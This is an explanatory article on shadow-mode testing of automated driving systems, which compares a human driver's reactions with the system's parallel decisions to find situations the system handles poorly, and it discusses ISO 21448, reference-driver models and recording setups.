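# Using a human driver's reactions to find situations that an automated driving system handles poorly

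## What comparing a driver with the system can reveal

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perceive the road, predict what other road users will do, plan a path and control the vehicle. One way to find situations that the system handles poorly is to let a person drive while the system receives the vehicle's sensor data and computes what it would do. Moments in the recorded drive when the system's decision differs from the driver's may be such situations.

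For example, a driver travelling at 50 km/h along a street with parked cars on both sides brakes when a pedestrian steps out between two of them. The automated system is not controlling the car, and its plan at that moment is to hold 50 km/h. The car covers about 14 metres per second at that speed, and a hard stop at 7 m/s² takes roughly another 14 metres, so a system that braked one second after the driver would need twice the distance to stop. Software on board compares the two decisions, finds a large difference and adds a flag to the few seconds of recording around it, which are called a sample.

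The inference behind the flag is simple. Driver and system faced the same street at the same moment, and the driver judged that it called for braking. If the driver was right, and if holding speed was not also an acceptable thing to do, then the system perceived, predicted or decided worse than the task required, which makes this a limited-performance sample. Both ifs can fail. The driver may have braked to look at a parking space. In a milder version of the case, the system may have planned to brake half a second later with room to spare. A disagreement is therefore evidence of a weakness and no proof of one. Write D for a disagreement and L for a limited-performance sample, and Bayes' rule gives the weight of that evidence:

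$$\frac{P(L\mid D)}{P(\text{not }L\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid L)}{P(D\mid \text{not }L)}\times\frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not }L)}$$

The method depends on the first factor on the right. This is the rate at which driver and system disagree on samples that the system handles poorly, divided by the rate at which they disagree on samples that it handles well. If the two rates were equal, the factor would be 1 and an engineer would learn nothing from a flag.

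### The parts of the system, and the open loop

Perception turns camera images, radar echoes and laser scans into a list of objects and lanes. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands. Su describes the same four modules in a report for the Chinese trade outlet 42HOW. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to find difficult situations, divides them into perception and everything that concerns trajectories.

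A failure in perception, prediction or planning can result in a plan to hold 50 km/h. Perception may have missed the pedestrian because a parked car hid most of her body. It may have detected her, but the prediction was that she would wait at the edge of the parked car. Or perception and prediction may both have been right, but the planner left too small a margin. These failures look alike from the outside. Some developers now train a single network to produce a path directly from camera images, which may leave no list of objects to inspect afterwards.

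The comparison is an open-loop test, meaning that the system's decisions do not change what happens next. Half a second after the driver starts to brake, the car has slowed to about 37 km/h. The system would not have slowed the car, but its sensor data now come from the slowing car, and its next plan starts from a position and speed that the driver chose. The recording therefore cannot show whether the system would have hit the pedestrian or braked late and stopped just short. A closed-loop test, on a test track or in a simulation, can at least address that question because the system's decisions move the vehicle and other road users can respond.

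*Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation* (Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues, 2017) names this as the main shortcoming of running a driving function in parallel with human drivers, and proposes starting a simulation from the recorded scene. *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021), a doctoral thesis at Darmstadt, describes the same difficulty with sensor data. Once the system's planned path has moved away from the car's real path, the real sensors no longer show objects where they would appear from the planned position. The first moment of a disagreement is therefore more informative than the seconds that follow it. Open-loop testing does let developers test an immature system in real traffic without adding risk, because the system does not control the brakes or the steering.

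### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

In the pedestrian case, every sensor and processor may have worked as its designers intended. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronics and software, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without such faults. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published ISO 21448 for vehicle functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms to understand their surroundings. The standard addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, and its central term is "functional insufficiency", which has two forms.

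An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the requirements. For example, if no requirement says that the car should slow beside a row of parked vehicles, the system may drive past them at full speed, as specified. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives examples such as too little computing power, a front radar with too short a range, or steering hardware that cannot turn the wheels as the plan requires. Older papers use different terms. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, which draws on the standard's 2019 forerunner, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) wrote "performance limitation" for what the 2022 vocabulary calls a "performance insufficiency", and "triggering event" for a "triggering condition".

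A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) quotes the full definition, which also covers reactions that leave the system unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives glare, bad weather and unusual road users as typical examples. An insufficiency in the system causes harm only when a condition triggers it, so a detector that is weak on half-hidden pedestrians does no harm on an empty motorway.

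When a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency in one part of the system, that part produces what the standard calls an output insufficiency, which may or may not lead to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. In the pedestrian case, the parked car that hides her legs is the triggering condition. The detector's difficulty detecting partly hidden people is the functional insufficiency, her absence from the object list is the output insufficiency, and holding 50 km/h is the hazardous behaviour.

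A method that compares only behaviour can miss a perception failure that does not change what the car does. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) considers a network that meets a kind of stop sign it has never seen. The car may drive on if the network fails to recognise the sign, but it stops if the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires a stop. In the second case a driver would stop too, so the method would flag nothing, although the detector has shown the same weakness. The comparison can also reveal a weakness before it causes harm. In an example from Putze, a truck ahead carries plates of ice on its roof, and the system, which does not recognise the load, keeps its usual distance. Harm comes only if the ice falls. A human driver who notices the ice and drops back would produce a disagreement before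 then, even on a trip where the ice never falls.

ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. Comparing the system with a driver is most useful for finding unknown hazardous scenarios, because a driver can react to a scenario that nobody has described in advance. ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision, so its terms may change again.

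### Why these samples are hard to find by other means

Most driving is uneventful. Willers and colleagues describe a long-tail problem, in which an enormous number of scenarios each have a low probability. Some of these scenarios are dangerous, and catching them by chance would take a practically impossible number of driving hours. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) reports an estimate that traditional testing could take decades, or hundreds of millions of miles, to cover the full range of situations. Rahmani and colleagues point out that common situations also dominate training data, so developers end up optimising their systems for routine conditions.

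A situation that one driver meets only once in fifty years still occurs several times a day in a fleet of 100,000 cars in daily use. A large fleet will therefore record situations such as a pedestrian between parked cars, but they are hard to find among all the hours of uneventful driving.

People can find the system's mistakes by labeling the recordings. They draw a box around every object in every frame, and a program compares the boxes with the system's own list of objects. One camera at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. Good labels are expensive and scarce, as Willers and colleagues note, and poor ones make the test results misleading.

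A cheaper idea is to let the network report where it is unsure, and to keep only those samples. This runs into a property of the networks themselves. A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The confidence assigned to each class depends only on the gaps between the scores. With two classes and scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring class receives 73 per cent. With scores of 20 and 10, it receives 99.995 per cent. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. In such a network, the scores and the gaps between them can keep growing in proportion as an input moves further from the training data, so a very strange image can receive a very confident answer. Willers and colleagues cite evidence that networks of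 the usual design tend to be overconfident even on inputs close to their training data, so a detector that misses a pedestrian may still assign high confidence to a clear road.

There are better ways to measure how unusual a sample is. Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022) kept a human in the search in *A-Eye*, described below, but Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) do without one in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. Schmidt and colleagues argue that lists of difficult cases compiled by example do not scale, so they use the distribution of the data to identify unusual samples, with strong results on standard perception benchmarks. But an unusual sample may not matter for driving. Rahmani and colleagues give the example of an unusual object far from the road, which is an anomaly but poses no challenge to the vehicle.

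### What the driver's reaction supplies, and what it lacks

A driver mostly brakes for things that matter to the drive. Willers and colleagues give the example of an emergency-braking system in a car at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. Common metrics count that miss the same as one directly in front of the car. A driver would not brake for that pedestrian either, so the driver and the system would not disagree, and nobody would spend time on the sample.

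The judgement also takes no extra effort from the driver, who had to make it anyway. It is even more useful because it is independent of the network. The driver's eyesight and experience do not come from the network's training data, and a difference between the two is visible even when the network has high confidence in a wrong answer.

The *A-Eye* experiment gives some evidence that human reactions can be used to find useful training data. Kowol and colleagues had one person drive in a simulator while seeing only the output of a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel of the image to a class such as road or pedestrian. A second person saw the original scene and intervened when the driving became dangerous. The interventions marked scenes that the network had probably recognised badly, and adding such scenes to the training data improved pedestrian detection in safety-relevant episodes.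 Perception errors were much easier to identify in this set-up than they would be on a public road, because a human did the planning and steering. When a driver disagrees with a complete driving system, the cause may also be the system's planning or control.

A brake pedal record contains the time and pressure of braking, but not the pedestrian's location, a label for what she is, or the module at fault. Su reports that companies struggle with this in practice, mistaking perception failures for decision errors and finding that much of the data cars send back is useless for the purpose that triggered the upload. The comparison can also miss perception failures. If a detector loses an object for a few frames but the tracking software bridges the gap, the car's planned behaviour stays normal and the comparison reveals nothing. The driver's reaction marks a moment that a person or another program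 still has to examine.

### One idea under several names

The industry usually calls this method shadow mode. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla as the first company to propose selecting data in this way on mass-produced cars. The term also covers methods that don't compare the system with a driver. According to Su, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, disclosed in 2021 that the company used 221 triggers for sending data back, some of which had nothing to do with the driver, such as a radar detecting an object that the camera does not, or a detection box shaking from frame to frame. Su adds that Chinese carmakers mostly use the term more narrowly, to mean comparing the system's decisions with the driver's.

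Academic researchers were also developing ways to compare a driver with the system. A statistical proof of safety would need hundreds of millions of test kilometres, and Koenig and colleagues saw customer cars as a way to use a fraction of the billions of kilometres that people drive every year. Researchers at Darmstadt developed the approach into Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO) and called the testing itself "silent testing". In Wang's version, a virtual automated vehicle runs in parallel with the real one, and the real vehicle's driver makes decisions at the same time but independently. That driver can be a human or an earlier automated system. If it is an automated system, a disagreement is between two machines and involves no human judgement.

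*Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) illustrates the approach with two simulated cases and one from real traffic. These cases show that the method runs, but they are too few to show how much it finds. *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles* (Wang, Storms and colleagues, 2024) extends the method and relates it to the terms used in ISO 21448. Silent testing can also test a single part of the system, as in the trial on lane-marking detection that Wang's project page, *Verification and validation*, describes.

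SAE's *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!* (2019), an opinion article by an engineer, uses "shadow driving" for the reverse arrangement, in which the system drives and a human watches, ready to take over. Its objections concern the danger of that practice and do not apply to a system that has no access to the controls.

The Shadow System, from two papers given at a conference in Nancy in 2022, falls between the two arrangements. *Validation of vehicles with automated features through the detection of behavioral differences* (2023) describes it as a framework that captures the driver's and the vehicle's commands independently and lets the driver take over directly at any time. *Identifying real-world problems with automated vehicles by detecting behavioral differences* (2023) applies it to steering and says explicitly that the method uses "the human driver as a reference" for whether the vehicle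 is operating safely, which the other names only imply.

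## Deciding whether the driver can serve as the reference

A driver's action is evidence against the system's decision only if the driver acted well and the system's different choice was not equally good. Let $x$ be the situation on the road, $h$ the driver's action and $s$ the system's decision. Let $A(x)$ be the set of acceptable actions, meaning all those that would be safe, lawful and reasonable in that situation. This set usually contains several actions. A flag is right if the system's decision is outside the set, written $s\notin A(x)$. However, no sensor records $A(x)$, and the onboard software measures only $d(h,s)$, the distance between the driver's action and the system's.

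How much this distance reveals depends on two quantities that the software does not measure. One is the driver's own error, $d(h,A)$, which is the distance from the driver's action to the nearest acceptable one. The other is the width of the set, $w(A)$, which is the largest distance between any two acceptable actions. Imagine going from $h$ to $s$ by a detour: to the acceptable action nearest to $h$, then across the set, then out to $s$. The direct distance cannot be longer than the detour, so

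$$d(h,s)\le d(h,A)+w(A)+d(s,A)$$

Rearranging gives a lower limit on the system's error, which is what an engineer wants to know:

$$d(s,A)\ge d(h,s)-d(h,A)-w(A)$$

Suppose the action is braking strength, and a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. Stopping in time takes about 5 m/s², and the tyres allow perhaps 8, so the acceptable range is 5 to 8 and its width is 3. The driver brakes at 7, which is within the range, so the driver's error is zero. The system plans not to brake, so it disagrees with the driver by 7. Subtracting the driver's error and the width of the range from this disagreement shows that the system's plan is at least 4 m/s² outside the acceptable range.

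Suppose a plastic bag blows across the road, and any braking from 0 to 1 m/s² is acceptable. The driver mistakes the bag for an animal and brakes at 6 m/s², while the system again plans not to brake. The disagreement is almost as large as before, but the driver's error is 5 and the width is 1, so the lower limit is zero and we can't infer from the disagreement that the system made an error.

### Four cases

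The method is meant to find situations in which only the system is wrong. For example, traffic cones close the right-hand lane of a motorway, and the driver moves over, but the system does not recognise the cones and plans to continue straight ahead.

*Only the driver is wrong.* A driver reading a message gets too close to a van that is slowing down. The system plans to brake at once, but the driver holds speed for another two seconds. The software flags the situation because of this large difference, but the flag is a false alarm, since the system's decision was acceptable. If developers then train the system to treat the driver's action as the correct answer, they teach it to brake late.

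The driver and the system can act differently even when both act acceptably. On a country road, a driver overtakes a cyclist as soon as the oncoming lane is clear, while the system plans to stay behind until the next straight. Their speeds and positions soon differ a lot, though neither has made a mistake. Acceptable actions can also form separate groups. A car approaching a broken-down vehicle in the middle of three lanes can pass it on either side, but the average of the two paths leads into the vehicle.

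*Both are wrong.* Suppose fog has cut visibility to 30 metres, and the driver and the system both hold 100 km/h. Their speeds match, so the software flags nothing and the sample is a miss. If the system had planned 80 km/h, the software might have flagged the difference. The flag would be right, because a hard stop from 80 km/h takes about 35 metres even with no reaction time, which is longer than the visible distance. But the driver's speed is even further from acceptable, so it would be useless as a correction.

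These cases determine the ratio of disagreement rates described earlier. The disagreement in the cones case comes from a sample that the system handles poorly, while those in the message and cyclist cases come from samples that it handles well. An engineer can therefore make flags more informative without changing the system by choosing a better driver and learning which situations leave room for choice.

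### What a good reference driver needs

The driver has to be competent and attentive, and attention varies from moment to moment. In a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, Olleja (2026) analysed more than 6,000 hours of driving in which a camera recorded where the driver was looking. Drivers who followed another car at a gap of 0.7 seconds looked away for slightly shorter periods than drivers at long gaps. In simulations, these shorter glances reduced their crash risk by about 25 per cent, but it stayed well above the risk at longer gaps. Drivers adapted more when closing in on the car ahead, and rarely started to look away once a collision was less than about three to five seconds off at the current closing speed.

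A driver is a better reference for a hazard that is already visibly approaching than for one that may appear suddenly while the driver is steadily following another vehicle at close range. An eye-tracking camera can help exclude moments when the driver is distracted, although Olleja cautions that a driver can look at something without perceiving it.

The driver and the system also need the same goal and route. A driver may slow down to read house numbers or to find a place to stop when the phone rings. The system has neither reason, and the recording shows only a car braking on an empty road. Similarly, if the driver leaves the motorway to buy fuel while the system is heading for the next city, their actions will differ at the exit even though both are driving well. Developers can give the system the driver's destination, or they can use the rest of the recording to find out which road the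 driver took and discard the seconds before an unexpected turn.

Researchers cannot always tell why a driver braked, even with video of the road. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) reconstructed 38 near-crashes in which another car had moved into the driver's lane. They assumed that the drivers braked because of this car, but they acknowledge that some may have reacted to something else.

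The driver and the system should also have comparable information. Suppose a driver at 120 km/h sees the brake lights of a stationary queue 400 metres ahead and lifts off the accelerator. The system's sensors reach 250 metres, so it does not react yet. Braking gently at 3 m/s² takes about 185 metres, which leaves the system roughly two seconds to spare after it detects the queue. Its later reaction is acceptable, so a flag would be a false alarm. If the sensors reached only 100 metres, the system would have to brake at 5.6 m/s², and the same flag would identify a real weakness in the hardware. Sometimes the system has more information than the driver. Its radar may detect a slow vehicle in fog before the driver can see it, or its side cameras may show a motorcycle in the driver's blind spot.

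Finally, the driver's reaction must show in the controls. A driver who notices a child near the kerb may only move a foot over the brake pedal, and the car's speed hardly changes. The near-crash study excluded two events because the researchers could not identify when the driver's reaction began. In one, the braking never reached their threshold, and in the other, the car was already slowing. They had already removed events in which the driver steered away instead of braking. That made sense for testing driver models that can only brake, but a shadow-mode program that monitored only the brake pedal would miss such events without anyone noticing.

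### Customers, test drivers and raters

Ordinary customers do by far the most driving, and they meet more unusual situations than any test team. But they vary in skill, attention and style. If one customer leaves a three-second gap on the motorway and another leaves less than a second, the same system's driving will differ from theirs at different moments. Olleja notes that an average driver may not be a good enough standard for approving an automated system, and that proposed standards therefore describe someone attentive, skilled and experienced, or "competent and careful".

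Finding weaknesses demands less of the driver than approving a system does. A mediocre driver who notices the cones is still useful, as long as developers do not assume that everything else the driver does is correct. Developers can review the flags afterwards and discard the bad ones, which they could not do if a single comparison decided whether the car was fit for sale.

Trained test drivers can follow a set route, keep to a set speed and explain aloud why they braked. But they are expensive, and training does not guarantee constant attention. The drivers in Olleja's glance data were employed to collect it, and Olleja warns against assuming that they looked at the road as a safe reference driver would.

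Experts could also judge the driver. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a type of study in which expert assessors record their opinion of a person's driving during the drive. A driver counts as competent while the relevant relationships, such as the gap to the car ahead, stay within "acceptable" ranges. This comes closer to measuring $A(x)$ than a single driver's action does, because a range allows for several good responses. But what people accept differs between countries and driving cultures, so a range that assessors set in one country may produce false alarms in another. Covering the variety of situations across Europe would take a much larger effort.

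People can also judge recorded scenes from a desk. *DriveAgent-R1* (2025) presents a driving system that uses a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text. The researchers compared the system with three licensed drivers, each with more than two years of experience. The drivers saw the front camera view, the current speed and an instruction such as to continue straight through the junction. They chose a sequence of four actions for the next eight seconds. Giving them the route removes one source of disagreement, but they had only the front view and no mirrors.

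Each of the three drivers judged a different third of the scenes, so the published human score averages over scenes that only one person judged. It cannot show how often two competent drivers would choose differently, which an engineer needs to know to estimate the width of $A(x)$.

Having several people rate each scene would provide that information. If each rater independently gives an acceptable answer 90 per cent of the time, at least two of three will do so in about 97 per cent of scenes. The gain is smaller when the raters all miss the same thing, such as a motorcycle outside the camera's view. A majority vote would hide cases where more than one action is acceptable. If three of five raters would overtake a cyclist and two would wait, both actions are probably acceptable, and the system should not be flagged for waiting. Rating each scene takes time, so raters are better suited to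 checking flags than to watching whole drives.

### Two computed drivers and 38 near-crashes

A computed driver model is a set of equations for how a human would respond. Distraction doesn't affect it, and it gives the same response each time it is given the same scene. United Nations Regulation 157, which sets approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems, includes two such models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance on which crashes a human could have prevented. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman tested whether these models behave like real drivers when another car cuts in ahead from a neighbouring lane.

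The regulation's first model, called the competent and careful driver model (CCDM) in the study, uses fixed limits. It does not respond until the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres sideways from the centre of its lane. It then waits 0.4 seconds for risk perception and 0.75 seconds for the braking delay, and brakes only if the time to collision (the distance to the other car divided by the closing speed) is below two seconds. Its deceleration rises to 7.6 m/s² within 0.6 seconds.

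The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), predicts both cars' paths and brakes in proportion to the threat. It computes two scores between 0 and 1, one for driving that is not defensive enough and one for an imminent crash. While the crash score is zero, braking rises in proportion to the first score, up to a comfortable 4 m/s². When the crash score is above zero, the model can brake at up to 6 m/s².

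The near-crashes came from SHRP2, a study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 American volunteers for up to three years. A database search found 685 cut-in events. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of them and kept 51. Olleja and colleagues dropped another 13, mostly because the other car was partly hidden or the video was poor. For the remaining 38, they marked the other car's position in the video and reconstructed both vehicles' movements. They then removed the driver's evasive braking by holding the car's speed constant from the moment its deceleration reached 0.2 m/s². In simulation, they put each model in control of the car while the other car repeated its original path.

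| | Human drivers | CCDM | FSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with a braking response | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the human | – | 27 | 10 |
| Median difference from the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Without braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. The CCDM failed to prevent three of those crashes, all involving a car that moved sideways relatively fast. Sideways speed matters because the model's delay is fixed at 1.15 seconds. A car 1.8 metres wide in the centre of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres of space on each side. If it drifts at 0.5 m/s, it is only about 5 centimetres over the lane marking when the delay ends. At 1.5 m/s, it is already 1.2 metres into the next lane. Human drivers can see that a car is swerving and react sooner.

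The FSM had the opposite problem. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human did, and in one it reacted to a car still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues also cite an earlier test on ordinary German motorway traffic, in which the FSM often braked for neighbouring vehicles that never crossed the lane marking. A model that brakes at every small movement may avoid a crash that no human could have avoided, and the crash would then wrongly count as preventable.

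The study is small and covers only one kind of conflict. It also favours the humans, because drivers in near-crashes avoided the crash by definition, so the 38 include no drivers who failed in similar situations. The earlier project had also removed events in which distraction played a part. On the other hand, two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and less experienced drivers tend to notice hazards later. The three crashes are still strong evidence against the CCDM, because a competent and careful driver should at least avoid the crashes that these volunteers avoided.

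Either model would cause errors as the reference in a shadow-mode comparison. With the CCDM as the reference, a system that braked just as late would not be flagged, even in the three events that ended in a crash. A system that sensibly ignored a small wobble in the next lane would trigger false alarms if it were compared with the FSM. Olleja and colleagues add that an automated system may be able to avoid a collision in more complex ways than braking alone. It could therefore react later than a reference driver and still be safe.

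Newer models are meant to correct these faults. Olleja discusses one by Waymo researchers that represents an unimpaired road user watching the conflict. The modelled road user starts to respond when events differ from what a driver would have expected, so the model doesn't need a fixed trigger such as 0.375 metres. Olleja judges that it accounts for surprise but not urgency, and a surprising situation may not require hard braking.

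Zhang, Wang and Shum (2026) propose in *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* to learn the reference from data. They have collected more than 7.5 million trajectories of road users from drone video, and they want to train a large model that outputs a range of human responses to a given scene. Developers could then check whether their system's behaviour falls between, for example, the 5th and 95th percentiles of human behaviour. A range matches $A(x)$ better than a single action does, but this is a position paper and reports no test of such a model.

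Common behaviour is also not always acceptable. If most drivers on a road follow too closely, a system that keeps a safe gap could fall outside the range of common behaviour. Data on emergencies may be scarce too. Olleja found few cases of hard braking in a German drone dataset of about 110,000 vehicles, so a model trained on such data may be least reliable in emergencies, where developers need it most.

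### Scoring the human instead

Researchers can also use the same comparison to judge the driver. In *How AI from Automated Driving Systems Can Contribute to the Assessment of Human Driving Behavior*, a study from Delft University of Technology, Driessen, Siebinga and colleagues (2024) use the automated system as the reference. Some insurers count how often a customer brakes hard, which penalises a driver who brakes for a child as much as one who was following too closely. The researchers wanted to separate necessary from unnecessary hard braking. The idea of a computer-generated reference for drivers goes back more than three decades, to a project called Generic Intelligent Driver Support.

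One of the researchers drove three short scenarios in a simulator, aiming for 50 km/h each time. In the "calm" drive, he stopped gradually behind two stationary buses. In the "aggressive" drive, he approached the same buses at full speed and braked at the last moment. In the "surprise" drive, the road was clear until a bus came out from behind a high wall and cut across his path, and he had to brake hard. The team then played the recordings to Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and subtracted the driver's actual speed from the speed Openpilot had computed as desirable.

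In the aggressive drive, Openpilot's desired speed fell well before the driver braked, which produced the largest negative difference of the three drives. In the surprise drive, it fell at about the same time the driver braked, because the wall had hidden the bus from the camera too. A count of hard braking would have treated both drives alike. The calm drive also produced some disagreement, although nobody had driven badly. Openpilot's desired speed was above the driver's on the empty road, and Openpilot later called for somewhat stronger braking as the buses came closer.

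Driessen and colleagues present this demonstration, with one driver and three staged drives, as a proof of concept. It matters for shadow mode because the measurement is symmetric. The distance from $h$ to $s$ is the same as the distance from $s$ to $h$, so the software would record the same number whichever side the analyst distrusts. A shadow-mode program looking for large speed differences would have wrongly flagged the aggressive drive as a possible weakness of Openpilot. The researchers knew that the driver was at fault only because they had planned it that way. In the surprise drive, the driver and system reacted together, but their agreement does not establish that 50 km/h was a sensible speed for a junction hidden behind a wall.

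### Which side is wrong

Which of the two reacted more cautiously is a first clue to which one was wrong. If the driver brakes and the system does not, the system's response is more suspect. The aggressive drive is an example of the reverse. But the more cautious response can also be wrong, as when a system brakes hard for the shadow of a bridge and the driver does not.

An analyst can also check whether the driver or the system later switches to the other's decision. In the aggressive drive, the driver eventually did what the system had planned much earlier, which suggests that the driver was late. A switch by the system is weaker evidence that the system was late. In an open-loop test, its plan may come to resemble the driver's action because the driver has slowed the car, even if the system never detected the hazard.

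The seconds after the disagreement are often more useful because they show whether the object on the road was a pedestrian or a plastic bag, and whether the queue behind the crest was real. An analyst can use the recorded distance and speed to calculate how much braking the situation required, and so reconstruct part of $A(x)$ from information that neither side had at the time. Traffic law settles some other cases, such as when the driver runs a red light while the system plans to stop. A near-crash does not settle a case by itself. In 14 of the 38 cut-ins, the cars would not have touched even if the driver had never braked, but few passengers would call holding speed acceptable.

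A large fleet adds evidence that no single recording contains. Suppose that engineers sort the recordings by driver $i$ and type of situation $j$, and write the average disagreement as

$$D_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the driver's contribution, $b_j$ is the situation's contribution, and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder. A high $a_i$ means that one person disagrees with the system almost everywhere, which suggests an unusual driving style. A high $b_j$ means that many different people disagree with it in the same kind of place, such as beside a row of traffic cones, which makes a weakness in the system more likely. Driessen and colleagues apply this reasoning to drivers when they argue that an imperfect system can still identify people who deviate from it more than others over a long period. However, $b_j$ can also be high where the system is right and most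 drivers are wrong, such as at a stop sign that nearly everyone rolls through.

Someone has to judge the samples that remain unclear. Driessen and colleagues ask whether the final arbiter of good driving should be an expert driver or an AI agent, and they leave the question open. An expert can consider reasons that the recording does not contain, but experts differ in style, as other drivers do. It is therefore safer to show an unclear sample to several experts, without labelling which action the system planned and which the driver took. If they all reject the same action, the analyst can treat it as the worse one. If they disagree, the situation probably allowed both actions, and the analyst should remove the flag.

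## Recording what the driver does and what the system would do

A car can follow only one set of commands at a time. When either the driver or the system controls it, the other's intended actions are not carried out, and nobody sees what they would have led to. Developers can set up the recording in four ways, and each leaves a different part of the comparison unobserved.

| Arrangement | What is observed | What can no longer be known | Risk on the road | Data to store |
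|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode: a person drives and the system only computes | The driver's actions and their results, and the system's plans | What would have happened if the car had followed the system | None added by the system | Sensor data around each flag, both decisions, software version |
| Takeover: the system drives and a person supervises | The system's driving and its results until the takeover | What the system would have done next | The system's mistakes, until the supervisor reacts | Sensor data and system plans from before the takeover, the supervisor's reason |
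| Separate controls: both act at once and sensors measure each side | Both sides' control movements | How the side without control would have acted if the car had responded to it | Mistakes by the side that moves the car | Both control signals, and which side moved the car |
| Replay: the system receives a recorded human drive later | The driver's actions, and the plans of any software version | The same as in shadow mode, and anything the sensors did not record | None | Complete sensor data and calibration |

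All four need to record the driver's decisions and the system's decisions on the same clock. At 50 km/h, a timing error of 0.2 seconds corresponds to almost 3 metres of road, and an engineer could mistake it for a late reaction. The software should also store the system's whole planned path, because the current command can be ambiguous. For example, the current brake command is zero both when the system plans to brake for a pedestrian in half a second and when it has not detected the pedestrian.

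Replay, which Driessen and colleagues used when they ran their recorded simulator drives through Openpilot, is the easiest arrangement to repeat. An engineer can run old recordings through a new version of the software and compare both versions with the same driver's reaction. Aurora, a developer of self-driving vehicles, similarly turns events from its road tests into virtual tests. If a cyclist passed one of its vehicles, specialists review the recording and label the cyclist's category and speed. Developers can then check whether a new version of the perception software detects the cyclist correctly.

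An engineer can replay only what the car stored. If a fleet keeps only recordings in which the old software disagreed with the driver, engineers can check whether new software removes those disagreements, but they can't find situations that the old software handled well and the new software handles badly. To find those, the fleet must also store a random sample of driving in which the old software and the driver agreed. Each recording must also begin before the moment being tested, because tracking software estimates an object's speed from several frames. A replay that began at that moment would give the system less information than it had on the road.

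### The Shadow System and its separate steering wheel

In an ordinary car, the steering wheel turns with the front wheels, so when the system steers, it also moves the steering wheel under the driver's hands. A sensor on the steering column measures a single angle, which the driver and the system may both have affected. An engineer cannot easily work out from that angle what the driver alone would have done.

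To keep the driver's actions separate from the automated system's, the developers of the Shadow System built the Shadow Steering Wheel, which lets them measure the driver's and the automated vehicle's steering movements independently. *Identifying real-world problems with automated vehicles by detecting behavioral differences* describes the technique as non-intrusive and argues that checks of an automated car should be independent of the car's own control system. *Validation of vehicles with automated features through the detection of behavioral differences* states that, within a defined safety range, the driver and the vehicle can each carry out commands without affecting the other.

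The safety range has to be narrow, and a short calculation shows why. If the two sides' front-wheel angles differ by $\delta$ (in radians), the sideways accelerations of their paths differ by about

$$\Delta a_y=\frac{v^2\,\delta}{L}$$

where $v$ is the speed and $L$ is the distance between the front and rear axles. This ignores tyre slip. Take a difference of 1 degree at the front wheels, which is roughly 15 degrees at the steering wheel of a typical car, and an axle distance of 2.7 metres. At 50 km/h, the two paths are about 0.6 metres apart after one second. At 100 km/h, they are 2.5 metres apart, which is enough to put one of the two cars in the next lane. A range that is harmless in town would therefore be dangerous on a motorway.

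The Shadow System's developers say their method can identify safety-critical and problematic scenarios objectively and in real time. A difference in steering angle is an objective measurement, but it can occur when neither the driver nor the system is driving badly. For example, the two will differ throughout a gentle bend if the driver cuts it slightly and the system stays in the middle of the lane.

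Separate controls can also affect how the driver steers. People steer by making a small movement, watching how the car responds and correcting. If the car follows the system within the safety range, the driver's small movements have no effect, and the driver may turn the wheel further to get a response. The measured difference then grows even though the driver still wants to follow the same path. An engineer should therefore give more weight to when a difference starts than to how large it becomes.

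Some designs deliberately connect the driver and the automation. *Pairdriver™ Steering Collaborative Control for Automated Driving* proposes power steering that lets the driver steer over the automation without switching it off, and feel through the wheel where the automation is heading. This may help the two cooperate, but it makes the driver a worse reference, because the driver feels the system's decision before reacting to the road. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* distinguishes this coupled steering from uncoupled designs, in which the steering wheel need not turn with the front wheels. Most of the studies it covers used driving simulators, and few used real vehicles.

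### Takeovers as flags

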